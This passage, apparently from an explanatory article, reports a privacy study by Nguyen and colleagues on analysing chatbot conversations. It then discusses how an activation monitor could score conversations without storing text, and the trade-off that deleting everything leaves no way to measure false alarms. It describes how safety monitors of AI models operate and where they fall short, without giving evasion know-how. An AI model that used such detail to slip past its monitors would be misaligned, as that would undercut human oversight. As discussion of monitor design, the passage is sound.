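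The conversations also contain details about partners, relatives and friends who never agreed to any analysis. For their study, Nguyen and colleagues ran the language models locally so that no conversation went to an outside AI provider, and they paraphrased the quotations they published. They recommend that companies collect as little as possible, tell users how the monitoring works and give them control over it.

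An activation monitor could follow part of this advice by computing each score during the conversation, acting on it if necessary, and then deleting it. The model computes the activations anyway, so the monitor would not need to store any extra text. But a developer who deletes everything cannot find out how often the alarms are wrong, because that requires some conversations that people have read and labeled. Users could donate conversations for this purpose, although those who donate may differ from those who most want to keep their chats private.
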